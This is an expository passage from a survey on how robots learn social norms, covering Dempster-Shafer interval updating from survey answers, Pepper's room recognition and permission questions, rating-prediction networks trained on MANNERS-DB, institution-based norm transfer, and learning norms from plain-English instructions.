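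The learner therefore needs a convention, and the equations that Sarathy and colleagues give before the algorithm suggest one. They calculate the conditional from the incoming evidence, in which the person's answers do have mass. A yes then counts as [1, 1], a no as [0, 0] and a blank as [0, 1]. The published results fit this convention closely.

Anyone can use it to do the update by hand. The table shows how three answers change the interval for the norm "talking is permitted", with a weight of 0.9 on the old interval and 0.1 on the new answer.

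| Answer | Lower number | Upper number | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] | 1 |
| Yes | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | [0.1, 1] | 0.9 |
| Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 | [0.19, 1] | 0.81 |
| No | 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | [0.171, 0.9] | 0.729 |

A yes raises the lower bound of the belief interval, and a no reduces both bounds. The conditional formula adds little here, because it only turns each yes into a 1 and each no into a 0.

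Fagin and Halpern designed their formula for harder cases, such as the three prisoners puzzle. A jailer will pardon one of three prisoners, chosen at random, and execute the others. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die, and the jailer truthfully names *b*. If *a* is to be pardoned, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows which he tends to choose. Dempster's original method puts *a*'s chance of survival at exactly 1/2, which is correct only if the jailer names *b* whenever he can. Fagin and Halpern's formula gives the interval [0, 1/2], which covers every way the jailer might choose. The survey answers aren't ambiguous in this way, but a robot would face a similar problem if a librarian told it "not here" and it didn't know whether "here" meant the table or the whole building.

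The prisoner's chance was exactly 1/3 before he asked, so the answer made his belief vaguer. This effect is called dilation, and *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) examines it as a general hazard of updating intervals.

### What the width measures

In the hand-worked example, the width falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Each answer multiplies both numbers by p₁, which is 0.9 here, and then adds the same amount to both, either 0.1 or nothing. The gap between them therefore shrinks by the same factor whether the answer is yes or no, and after n complete answers the width is p₁ⁿ.

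The width of the interval therefore depends only on how many answers the learner has received, not on whether they agree. Twenty yeses in a row lead to [0.88, 1], while ten yeses alternating with ten noes, starting with a yes, lead to [0.42, 0.54]. The disagreement moves the center of the interval, but both intervals are 0.12 wide.

Sarathy and colleagues interpret the width differently. Both papers say that the uncertainty left at the end of a run reflects people's imperfect agreement, but the results don't support this. Everyone said that reading is allowed in the library, and the learner ended at [0.63, 1.0]. Only 42% said that talking is allowed, and the learner ended at [0.27, 0.64]. Both intervals are 0.37 wide, and the interval for every other norm on which this learner received answers is within 0.01 of that width.

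Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020) found the same pattern in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, where they used the algorithm to learn how people interpret polite requests. They asked 37 students what a speaker might mean by sentences such as "Can you get some noodles?" When the listener was a waiter, 84% chose the most popular interpretation and far fewer the least popular, yet all six intervals were about 0.267 wide. Wen and colleagues correctly state that the number of data points directly determines the amount of ignorance.

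The results also show that a robot given the same answers in a different order would learn slightly different norms. With fixed weights, each new answer reduces the influence of all the earlier ones, so later answers count for more. Two interpretations of the noodle request each had the support of 43% of participants, but one ended with a belief interval of [0.343, 0.610] and the other with [0.308, 0.576].

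The weights also determine how many examples the learner needs. The library runs in the companion paper used answers from 30 people. If the 0.37 intervals also rest on 30 answers each, the old interval had a weight of about 0.967. At that weight, a first yes moves [0, 1] only to [0.03, 1], and the lower bound takes 48 consecutive yes answers to reach 0.8. By comparison, many three-year-olds will object after seeing a single action.

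Giving new answers more weight makes the learner adapt faster but also forget earlier answers. If old and new count equally, three yeses move the interval to [0.875, 1], but one no then drops it to [0.44, 0.5]. That narrow interval excludes 0.75, the share of people who said yes. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), which describes a humanoid robot called Pepper, uses the same notation but gives the first answer even more weight, starting each new norm at [1, 1] or [0, 0].

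Slow narrowing also works against norms for specific contexts. Wen and colleagues had the system accept a norm only if the center of its interval was above a threshold. It accepted 115 norms with a threshold of 0.5 and only six with 0.81. While an interval is still wide, its center stays near the middle, even if all the answers agree. The widths in their results imply a weight of about 0.965 on the old interval, and at that weight 20 yeses in a row raise the center only to about 0.75. Norms that specified both the place and the listener's role had 17 to 20 answers each, so none of them could have passed the higher threshold, and none of the six accepted norms specified both. Because more specific contexts have less data each, a learner with this rule will tend to fall back on general norms for that reason alone.

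### From the library to the boardroom

People visiting a building don't always know where one context ends and the next begins. Sarathy and colleagues tested how this affects learning by simulating two agents that walk from a library into a boardroom. The agents' observations are survey answers about the two scenes. Agent 1 always knows which room it is in. Agent 2 is unsure only around the threshold, where it counts its observations toward both rooms.

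The next table gives the share of survey participants who said each action was allowed, and each agent's final interval. The survey had no answers about drinking in the library or using computers in the boardroom. Sarathy and colleagues included these two cases to see how the learner handles missing information.

| Action and room | Said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, library | 100% | [0.63, 1.00] | [0.75, 0.97] |
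| Talking, library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking, library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers, library | 95% | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |
| Using computers, boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |
| Drinking, library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |
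| Drinking, boardroom | 72% | [0.44, 0.81] | [0.44, 0.81] |

Agent 1 learns separate intervals for each room, ending with a high one for talking in the boardroom and a much lower one for talking in the library. Every interval contains the share of people who said yes, but an interval built this way always does when yeses and noes are evenly mixed. After 30 answers, its lower bound is about 0.63 times the share, and its upper bound is 0.37 above the lower bound. Sarathy and colleagues point out that they never gave the learner the percentages, but they did give it the answers needed to calculate them. The test therefore shows that the learner can summarize answers by room, but not that it can predict what other people would say.

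Agent 2 does worse. For talking in the library it ends at [0.57, 0.78], although only 42% of people said yes. This interval is narrower than Agent 1's and also wrong. It is what Agent 1's interval would become after about 15 further answers, all of them yes:

lower number: 0.60 × 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.56

upper number: 0.60 × 0.64 + 0.40 = 0.78

where 0.60 is the weight that remains on the old interval after 15 more answers (0.967¹⁵). Everybody said that talking is allowed in the boardroom, so the extra yeses must have come from there. The same mixing pulled down Agent 2's interval for walking in the library, since most people rejected walking in the boardroom.

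Sarathy and colleagues had expected that an agent unsure of its context would be less certain about the norms, but also that its intervals would narrow because it would count some observations twice. For norms with answers from both rooms, the double counting had the larger effect, and the intervals narrowed. If a robot in this position used interval width to decide whether it knew enough to act, it would be more confident than Agent 1 about talking in the library, with less reason to be.

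Missing answers have the opposite effect. Agent 1 finished with [0.60, 0.96] for using computers in the library. Agent 2 had the same library data, but then it reached the threshold and took in data from people who had given no answer about computers. Each missing answer counted as [0, 1] and widened Agent 2's interval, which ended at [0.36, 0.98]. Missing answers that come first have no effect, because mixing [0, 1] with [0, 1] changes nothing. This is why the two agents have the same interval for drinking in the boardroom. Skipping the update whenever there is no answer would be a simple fix.

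Sarathy and colleagues suggest that robots could notice such mistakes by comparing their intervals with each other. Two agents could count as agreeing if their intervals overlap or if the centers are close. For talking in the library, [0.27, 0.64] and [0.57, 0.78] overlap, so Agent 2 would pass the overlap test despite its error. The centers, about 0.46 and 0.68, are a better guide. The researchers also suggest comparing an interval with human consensus statistics. This would expose the error immediately, but a robot that had those statistics would not need to learn the norm.

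The answers could also help an agent work out where it is. If 42% of people in a library think talking is allowed, the probability of 15 yeses in a row is about two in a million. Such a run is good evidence that the agent has left the library. The algorithm can't use this evidence, because it takes the agent's certainty about its context as an input and never updates it from the answers.

### Doing without a prior

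Sarathy and colleagues consider it an advantage of Dempster-Shafer theory that the learner needs no prior. The Bayesian robot in the earlier library example needed one, and its conclusion depended heavily on it. A designer who knows nothing about a community may have no good reason to choose one set of starting beliefs over another, and the interval [0, 1] accurately represents that lack of knowledge.

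*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) makes a broader statistical case for this view. It argues that any method whose degrees of belief are ordinary probabilities tends to assign high probability to certain false hypotheses. Belief functions can avoid this, but only if they also meet a condition the paper calls validity. Sarathy and colleagues do not guarantee that their learner meets this condition, and with equal weights it can exclude the right answer after four responses.

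A Bayesian can reply that the learner also makes assumptions, through its weights. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, recount a result by the statistician Peter Walley on learners that represent their beliefs as sets of probability distributions. If such a learner starts with completely vacuous beliefs, they remain vacuous however much data it sees. To learn anything, it must assume something about how one observation bears on the next. In the 2017 algorithm, p₂ encodes this assumption by setting how far one person's answer should move the estimate for the whole community.

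One choice of weights makes the connection exact. The algorithm sets its weights anew at each step, so a designer could let the old interval count for more as answers accumulate, with weights of 1/2 at the first answer, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. After n answers, of which y are yes, the interval is then

[y / (n + 1), (y + 1) / (n + 1)]

Two yeses and a no give [0.5, 0.75] in any order, so this also cures the bias toward recent answers. The same formula comes out of Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, a standard method for estimating proportions from very little data, when its one adjustable number, s, equals 1. The general version is

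[y / (n + s), (y + s) / (n + s)]

*Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) explains that s determines how quickly the two numbers converge. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) presents the model as a set of Bayesian priors used at once, and reports that Walley recommended an s between 1 and 2. Each prior acts like s earlier answers, and the priors differ in how many of those answers were yes. The interval runs from the lowest resulting estimate to the highest. With s = 2, the same three answers give [0.4, 0.8], so the designer's choice of s still affects the result.

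Piatti and colleagues show that models that start from this modest kind of ignorance may stop learning altogether once they allow for errors in the observations, even very rare ones. A robot can always mishear an answer, but the 2017 learner avoids the problem by assuming that the robot heard every answer correctly.

A Bayesian with a single prior can also keep track of how much evidence there is. Suppose the robot starts by treating every possible share of yeses as equally likely. If 13 of 30 people say that talking is allowed, it can be 95% sure that the share in the wider community is between roughly 27% and 61%. If all 30 say that reading is allowed, the range is about 89% to 100%. The range narrows with more answers and with more agreement, which is how Sarathy and colleagues wanted the width of their intervals to behave.

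The prior matters most when there are very few answers. After one yes, the same robot expects the next person to say yes with a probability of 2/3, while a robot that began as if it had already heard two yeses and eight noes puts it at 3/11. An interval has the advantage of making this dependence visible. But a learner with few examples needs some prior expectations. Children can learn from one action because they already expect there to be a right way of doing things. A robot that starts every norm at [0, 1] lacks that kind of help, so it needs more answers, although it also avoids being misled by a bad prior.

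### What the learner starts with

The learner has no prior about which actions are permitted, but its designers chose the actions, using lists written by 100 people. They also chose the operator, since the tests covered only permissions. The same algorithm could learn prohibitions from answers to a different question, but it would learn them separately, so it could assign high intervals to both "permitted" and "forbidden" for the same action.

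Each norm must also be learned separately. Sarathy and colleagues note that their format can represent links between norms, such as between a ban on yelling and a ban on talking, but the update doesn't use them. A robot that has heard 30 people condemn yelling in the library still has the interval [0, 1] for singing until someone answers a question about singing. At 30 answers per norm, the six actions in one room would take 180 answers, less any blanks, and the learner couldn't apply any of them to a seventh action or a third room.

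The context is a single label, "library". Some of the 42% who said that talking is allowed in the library may have been thinking of the checkout desk, and some of the others of the tables. The interval for a rule that differs between desk and tables would look just like the interval for a community that disagrees about the rule, and asking more people the same question would only narrow it. To separate the two cases, someone would have to give the learner "desk" and "tables" as different contexts. The robot would then need a way to recognize which one it was in. The simulated agents never had to do this, because the experimenters told them how sure to be about the context.

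## Learning what a room permits from camera images

A robot with a camera has to work out what kind of room it has entered. Researchers have linked norms to camera images in two ways. In the first, a robot learns to recognize types of room and builds a list of norms for each type by asking people. In the second, a neural network learns from thousands of human ratings to predict how appropriate an action would be in a given scene, without storing any rules. The first method needs far fewer examples, but the second can account for who is in the room.

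### Pepper's tour of a campus

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner drove the humanoid robot Pepper to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens at Penn State University. The robot went through the same steps at each place.

1. The robot turns its head from side to side and records a video.
2. A neural network converts each frame into a long list of numbers, called features, so that places that look alike get similar lists. The network, VGG-16, comes already trained on Places365, a large collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place, and does not change during the tour.
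3. The robot measures how far the new features are from the cluster centers it has stored for each type of room. If they are farther than a set threshold from every center, it reports that it does not know this kind of place. (The paper has this comparison the other way round in one passage, evidently by mistake.) Otherwise, a small classifier names the type.
4. The experimenter types in the correct name.
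5. The robot adds the new frames to its clusters for that type. A frame within the threshold pulls the nearest center toward itself, and a frame outside it starts a new center.
6. The robot asks up to three yes-or-no questions about what it may do there.

Suppose each list of features has only two numbers and the distance threshold is 6. Three frames have formed a kitchen cluster centered at (4, 2). A new frame at (7, 6) is 5 away, so it joins the cluster, and the center moves a quarter of the way toward it, to (4.75, 3). A frame at (12, 8) is 8.8 away from the new center, which is beyond the threshold. If the robot knows no other rooms, it reports an unknown place. If the experimenter then types "kitchen", the frame becomes a second kitchen center.

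Several centers per type let one name cover rooms that look quite different, as the two bathrooms on the tour did. If the threshold is too low, the robot treats every new kitchen as unknown and has to ask for its name, but if it is too high, the robot may make the worse mistake of taking a chemistry lab for a kitchen and applying the kitchen's norms there.

The whole cycle took about 58 seconds per location, and the three questions took another 10 seconds. Pepper correctly reported four of the five new types of location as unknown and named four of the five types it had already encountered. Ayub and Wagner report both results as 80%, but with only five trials of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

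Wrong guesses did no harm in this test because the experimenter typed in the correct name before the robot asked about any norms. If a robot working alone mistook a small library for an office, it would store the library's answers under "office" and apply them in every office it visited. The recognition also depended heavily on earlier training. Places365 includes kitchens, classrooms, libraries, offices and bathrooms, so Pepper was attaching names to distinctions its network could already make.

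### One answer, complete certainty

Pepper could talk loudly, talk quietly, be quiet, listen, watch and walk. It picked actions at random and asked only whether each one was permitted. The experimenter based the answers on earlier norm studies. The table shows Pepper's final belief intervals.

| Is the robot permitted to... | Bathroom | Classroom | Library | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
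| talk loudly | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| talk quietly | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| be quiet | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] |
| listen | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | not asked | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| watch | [0, 0] | not asked | [1, 1] | not asked | [1, 1] |
| walk | [1, 1] | not asked | not asked | [1, 1] | not asked |

Most of these intervals have no width, but each of those rests on a single answer, so the lack of width doesn't show that the robot has nothing left to learn. Pepper could ask at most 30 questions on the tour, three at each of ten places. The six intervals with some width come from conflicting answers, so each needed at least two. That leaves at most 18 answers for the other 18 intervals, and each needed at least one.

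It also follows that Pepper asked six questions a second time, in another room of the same type, and got the opposite answer each time. Ayub and Wagner write that the robot created its new norms "with 100% certainty", but none of the norms it rechecked on this tour held up. The experimenter may have varied the answers on purpose to reflect disagreement in the earlier studies.

The order of the answers also matters. A no followed by a yes left the interval at [0, 0.5], while a yes followed by a no left it at [0.5, 1], so the robot still favored the first answer even though the evidence was the same. Walley's formula from the previous section, with *s* set to 1, gives [0.33, 0.67] after one answer of each kind, in either order. It gives [0.5, 1] after a single yes, so Pepper needed a yes and then a no to become as cautious as the formula would have made it after the yes alone.

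### Which question to ask

Ayub and Wagner limited the robot to three questions per location so as not to annoy people, so it mattered which ones it chose. A standard method is to choose the question that is likely to reduce the robot's uncertainty the most. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) applies it to a robot that has to guess what a person is trying to do. Uncertainty there means entropy, which for a yes-or-no matter with probability *p* is

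H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. For each possible answer, the robot works out what its entropy would be afterward, and it averages these figures according to how likely each answer is. The value of the question is the expected drop:

ΔH = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

The robot asks only if it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting the person.

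Suppose one person's answer matches the community's norm 80% of the time. Pepper might start with a 50% estimate that an action it has never asked about is permitted. A yes would raise the estimate to 80% and a no would lower it to 20%. Either answer reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the question provides 0.28 bits of information. If the first answer is yes, asking again would move the estimate from 80% to either 94% or 50%, and would provide 0.18 bits on average. A robot that compares these values will ask about a new action first and return to the old one later.

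With Pepper's own intervals, this method would do worse than choosing questions at random, which exposed six of the robot's mistakes. A norm at [0, 0] or [1, 1] has no entropy, so another question about it would have no value and the robot would never ask about it again.

Better beliefs would not have helped Pepper find the contradictions on this tour either. Six actions in five types of room make 30 pairings, and Pepper had 30 questions. A robot that maximized information and initially treated every pairing alike would have asked about each one once. It would have filled the six gaps in the table but found none of the contradictions until it visited a third room of any one type.

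Pepper could learn more by using answers about one type of room to predict answers about others. It asked about listening in four types of room and heard "yes" every time. A learner that expected norms to carry over between rooms would have been fairly sure of the fourth answer after the first three, and could have asked about something else.

Expected information also does not measure how much harm a mistake would do. Pepper learned that it may not "watch" (capture camera images) in a bathroom. But before it could ask, it had to film the bathroom to recognize it. A cautious designer would build in the rule for such an action beforehand.

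### From rules to ratings

A list of norms for each type of room doesn't account for what changes in the room from hour to hour. In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept a simulated office the same and changed who was in it. Vacuuming was appropriate when the office was empty but not during a meeting, whereas Pepper would give the same answer in both cases.

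*Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2022) introduced MANNERS-DB, a dataset of 1,000 generated scenes of a robot in a simulated living room. The scenes vary in the number of people, children and animals, where they stand, which way they face and whether music is playing. For each scene, 15 people recruited online rated how appropriate it would be for the robot to do things such as vacuum, mop, carry drinks or start a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

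Most actions became more appropriate as the robot got farther from the nearest person, especially vacuuming, mopping and moving furniture. Starting a conversation became less appropriate with distance, so no single rule for living rooms would cover all of these actions.

The researchers trained several networks to predict the ratings. The input was 29 numbers describing the scene, such as the distance to the closest child, rather than an image. One of the models was a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible weights for each connection instead of a single fixed weight. The researchers ran it 100 times on each scene, drawing new weights from those ranges each time. Each run gave a predicted rating and an estimate of how much the ratings would vary.

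This lets the model separate two kinds of uncertainty that the belief intervals combined. If three runs predict ratings of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, and each also predicts that ratings will vary widely, then the model has had enough training data on this sort of scene and people disagree about it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data will not remove. If the runs predict 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5, the model has been trained on too few scenes like this one. This is epistemic uncertainty, measured by the variance between runs, which is 1.5 here and 0.03 in the first case. A robot that can ask questions should do so when this variance is high.

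Tjomsland and colleagues also tested whether the model could learn actions one after another. A network that trains only on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They countered this by making weights with lower uncertainty change more slowly.

The errors here are root mean squares, which give large misses extra influence. When the Bayesian network learned all 16 actions at once, its error was 0.48 points on the five-point scale. The error rose to 0.53 when the actions came in two batches and 0.63 when they came one at a time. An ordinary network's errors in the same three conditions were 0.46, 0.60 and 0.97. Learning the actions one at a time also left only an eighth as many examples for each, so forgetting is not the whole reason for the increase.

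These models are far from few-shot learners. The networks that learned everything at once trained on about 8,500 sets of ratings from a single room, whereas Pepper's whole table came from 30 answers.

### Separating the room from the people

Later, *GRACE* (2024) used MANNERSDB+, an extended version of the dataset with three robots, 1,000 scenes for each robot, and written explanations from the raters. *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning* (2024) had separate copies of a model learn from different data and combine their results. All the scenes were still set in a living room.

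Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, trained a network on six simulated spaces, one after another: a home, two large offices, a hallway, a meeting room and a small office. The network processed the room and the people separately, because the same arrangement of people can call for different behavior in different rooms. A crowded living room may mean a party, where a robot can serve food or start a conversation, while a crowded office may mean a meeting.

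A segmentation model, which finds and outlines objects in a picture, first locates the people, animals and robots. The system then makes two pictures from the original. One shows only the silhouettes of these figures on a plain background. The other shows the room with a plain box over each figure, plus ten decoy boxes copied from other scenes in the same room. Without the decoys, the boxes would still show the network how many people there were and where they stood.

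Each of the two pictures goes into its own branch, a small network already trained on ordinary photographs, which turns the picture into a list of 1,280 numbers. The system joins the two lists, and its final layers convert the 2,560 numbers into ratings for nine actions.

To limit forgetting, the researchers used replay. The system keeps 60 old examples, 5% of the training data, divided evenly among the rooms it has visited. While it learns a new room, it mixes in equal numbers of old examples. By the time it reaches the sixth room, it has only about 12 scenes from each of the other five. Pepper did something similar on a smaller scale. It deleted its images after each location but kept the center and spread of every cluster, and used these to generate artificial examples for retraining its classifier. It was never at risk of forgetting its norms, because it stored them in a table rather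 than in a network's weights.

The two-branch network had an error of 0.783 points, and its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.552. The next table shows how much the branches and replay each contributed to these results. Forgetting is the average rise in error on earlier rooms after the network has trained on later ones.

| Network | Training | Error | Correlation | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
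| Two branches | One room at a time, with replay | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| One branch | One room at a time, with replay | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Two branches | One room at a time, no replay | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| One branch | One room at a time, no replay | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Two branches | All rooms together | 0.76 | 0.57 | – |
| One branch | All rooms together | 0.75 | 0.58 | – |

Replay cut forgetting by more than half in both networks, with only 60 stored scenes. The second branch made much less difference, lowering the error from 0.79 to 0.78, which is smaller than the variation of 0.02 to 0.03 between splits of the data. When the network learned all the rooms together, one branch did slightly better than two.

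A variant that used no decoys and hid only the people's silhouettes in the picture of the room had an error of 0.82, worse than not separating room from people at all. Separation may help a little with learning rooms in sequence, but only if it is thorough. Changing the order of the rooms also had little effect, with errors between 0.78 and 0.80.

Karpinski and colleagues compared their system with three vision-language models, which rated the scenes without training on them. The models' errors were 0.84 to 0.86, and their correlations with the human ratings ranged from −0.16 to 0.22. The researchers conclude that such models' general knowledge is not enough alone. But these models were very small (0.5 to 3 billion parameters), so the comparison is weak evidence about large ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, though, even large models picked the best-rated action at most 65% of the time.

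One of the small models also helps estimate a baseline for error. Its ratings were slightly negatively correlated with the human ones, and its error was 0.864. Such a model can't do better than giving every scene the average rating, so guessing the average would give an error of roughly 0.86 or less. The two-branch network reduces that error by a tenth at most. It is better at ranking than at predicting exact ratings. It scored 0.375 on a stricter measure that also penalizes ratings that are too high, too low or too bunched together.

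All the scenes are computer-generated, and the test scenes came from the same six spaces as the training scenes. Nobody has tested the network on a second meeting room, the way Ayub and Wagner tested Pepper on a second kitchen. Each new office required 120 labeled training scenes, or about 3,200 individual ratings (120 scenes × 3 raters × 9 actions), whereas Pepper asked three questions. The system takes about 7.5 seconds to process an image, and it spends nearly all of that time finding the people. That would be fast enough for deciding whether to start mopping, but too slow for reacting when somebody walks in.

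### What an average of three raters hides

The human ratings in the 2026 study are averages from about three people per scene. If three raters give a robot's vacuuming 3, 3 and 3, they are all indifferent. If they give it 1, 3 and 5, the average is still 3, but one of them finds the vacuuming very inappropriate. A norm depends on whether people demand something of each other, so a learner should take that one objection into account, but the network receives only the average.

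Three raters also make a noisy average. Tjomsland and colleagues reported how closely any two raters agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For mopping in the area around the robot, the figure was 0.339, and for carrying cold food there it was only 0.043. The Spearman-Brown formula converts agreement *r* between single raters into the reliability of an average of *k* of them:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

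For three raters, this gives a reliability of 0.61 for mopping and 0.12 for cold food. About an eighth of the variation in the cold-food averages would therefore reflect real differences between scenes, and the rest would depend on who rated them. The highest correlation to expect from any model is the square root of the reliability, which is 0.78 for mopping and 0.34 for cold food. If the raters in the 2026 study agreed about as much as the earlier ones, some of the two-branch network's apparent error comes from the labels. The cold-food ratings may also mean that few people care, in which case there is no norm to learn.

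Some of the disagreement between raters is predictable. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) predicted ratings separately for each of the 444 raters of MANNERSDB+. It borrowed a method from recommender systems, which predict what a customer will like from the choices of customers with similar tastes. Predictions from models given only the scene correlated with individual ratings at about 0.30. When the models were also given the rater's identity, the correlation rose to between 0.53 and 0.57.

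It is hard to say how much of this improvement concerns norms, because the method also adjusts for people who rate everything high or low, and the researchers do not report how much that adjustment contributes by itself. The models also received each person's ratings of about 17 scenes before predicting the rest, so they would have no information about a visitor who had just arrived. A care robot could still learn over time which residents mind being vacuumed around.

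Predictions about individuals raise a further difficulty, because a norm belongs to a community. If a robot learns that one reader in a library doesn't mind noise, it has learned that reader's preference, but other readers may still object. *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) keeps information about both the group and individuals. It labels a robot's action as proper or improper by majority vote, but also scores a model by how often it would agree with a randomly chosen rater.

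However researchers combine the ratings, a scale from inappropriate to appropriate covers only part of what a norm can express. A rating of 5 for carrying drinks could mean that the robot may carry them or that it ought to. Pepper's questions in the test had the same limitation because they were all about permission.

### Whether a context is a place

Pepper's context is a type of room, while the two-branch network's context is a room together with the figures in it. Neither system can tell a librarian from a visitor, although a norm may apply to only one of them.

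In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) treat a context as an institution, which consists of roles, actions, objects and the norms that connect them. The definition doesn't refer to any particular place. Their "store" has one role (buyer), two actions (getting goods and paying) and two kinds of object (the goods and the place to pay). Its norms are that the buyer must get the right goods, must pay at the place to pay, and must get the goods before paying.

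To use the institution, somebody has to connect it to an actual setting, which the researchers call grounding. In their simulated shop, the buyer was a robot called Robby, the goods were a battery and the place to pay was the cash register. Robby then learned by trial and error, receiving a reward only when it had followed all the norms. With 13 items in the shop, Robby almost always failed when it used everything it could sense, a total of 162 numbers. It usually succeeded when the system gave it 39 numbers that described the scene mainly in terms of the institution.

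When the researchers grounded the goods in a drill instead of a battery, Robby bought the drill without any new training. They also connected the same institution to a factory yard, where a slower robot, Forky, had to lift boxes from a conveyor belt and leave them at a container's hatch. Lifting a box replaced getting goods, and leaving it replaced paying. With only what Robby had learned in the shop, Forky reached the hatch in most attempts. A robot that started from scratch in the yard had achieved nothing significant after 4 million steps.

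A shop and a factory yard look nothing alike, so a system that stores norms by appearance would have had to start again without any. The main advantage of institutions for a robot with few examples is that it can reuse norms in places that look different. Once it recognized a van as a place that lends books, it could apply everything it knew about borrowers, staff and desks in other libraries. Institutions can also overlap. Tomic and colleagues point out that people in a store also follow general rules, such as not bumping into each other, and that a robot that knew a gas station was a place of trade could assume it has to pay there.

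The researchers wrote Robby's norms and decided what counted as goods and who was the buyer, so Robby only had to find out how to comply. A robot that had to identify the goods and the buyer itself would need to recognize people's roles. Roles also matter at home. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a household test, a delivery person should not get a tour that a resident could have. Cameras give some clues to roles, such as a uniform or a place behind the checkout desk. They can't show whether the people chatting at the desk are staff, but any of those people could tell the robot.

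## Learning norms from instructions in plain English

The instruction "Only staff may go behind the desk" gives a robot the action, the place and the role. The robot still has to convert the sentence into a form it can store, and decide what to do when people's instructions conflict. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a learner that does both. It runs in Companion, a cognitive architecture (a general framework for building agents) from Northwestern University that combines a language parser, a reasoning engine and a large store of everyday knowledge.

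### From a sentence to stored evidence

Suppose somebody tells the system, "Do not eat on the bus."

1. The parser turns the sentence into logical statements. There is an eating event, it happens on a bus, nobody is named as the eater, and a negation covers all of this. The concepts come from NextKB, a knowledge base that classifies everyday actions and places.
2. Where a word is ambiguous, the parser keeps all the meanings it knows. In "You can run in the park", for example, "run" could refer to a person or to flowing water.
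3. Hand-written rules check whether the sentence introduces a norm. They look for an operator, a behavior and, optionally, a context. The behavior must be something a person can do, which rules out the flowing water, and the context must be a kind of location.
4. The system puts what it has found into a norm frame, a record with four slots.
5. It searches its memory for a frame with the same behavior and context. If there is one, the sentence becomes further evidence for that frame. Otherwise the system stores the new frame.
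6. It gives a mass of 0.9 to the claim that eating on the bus is forbidden, and leaves 0.1 uncommitted because Olson and Forbus don't want it to trust any speaker completely.

| Slot | Content after "Do not eat on the bus" |
|---|---|
| Behavior | eating |
| Context | bus |
| Evaluation | forbidden |
| Prevalence | empty |

The system accepts a norm once the center of its belief interval reaches 0.9. One sentence produces the interval [0.9, 1], whose center is 0.95, so the system learns from a single example. The learner that Sarathy and colleagues built from survey answers would need 48 yeses in a row to raise its lower bound to 0.8. Both systems use Dempster-Shafer theory, and most of the difference comes from how far their designers let one person's statement move the interval.

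### "Can", "should" and "must not"

The evaluation slot has three basic values: obligatory, optional and forbidden (Olson and Forbus call the last "impermissible"). An action is permitted if it is obligatory or optional. The rules assign a value based on the wording.

| Wording | Value |
|---|---|
| "ought to", "should", "must", or a bare command such as "Sit in church" | obligatory |
| "can", "may" | optional |
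| "should not", "must not", "cannot", "do not" | forbidden |

Logicians usually take "may" to mean "permitted", which leaves open whether the action is also required. Olson and Forbus take it to mean "permitted but not required", because they expect speakers to be as specific as they can. A driver who thought passengers had to eat on the bus would not tell them that they may. Questions use the broader meaning, since a passenger who asks "Can I eat here?" only wants to know whether eating is forbidden.

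The table loses some distinctions that matter to people. "You should hold the handrail" is weaker than "You must hold the handrail", but both produce an obligation with the same mass. "Must" can also describe a means to an end. Olson and Forbus acknowledge this use but map the word to "obligatory" anyway, so "You must press the button to get off" would presumably become a social duty.

### Why prevalence has its own slot

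Olson and Forbus separate the two conditions in Malle and colleagues' definition of a norm, prevalence and demand, because people can demand behavior that many of them fail to follow. For example, most people think cheating is wrong, yet cheating is common. In a norm frame, "You should not steal" fills the evaluation slot, and "People sometimes steal" fills the prevalence slot, which has five values from "never" to "continuously". Each sentence changes the evidence only for its own slot.

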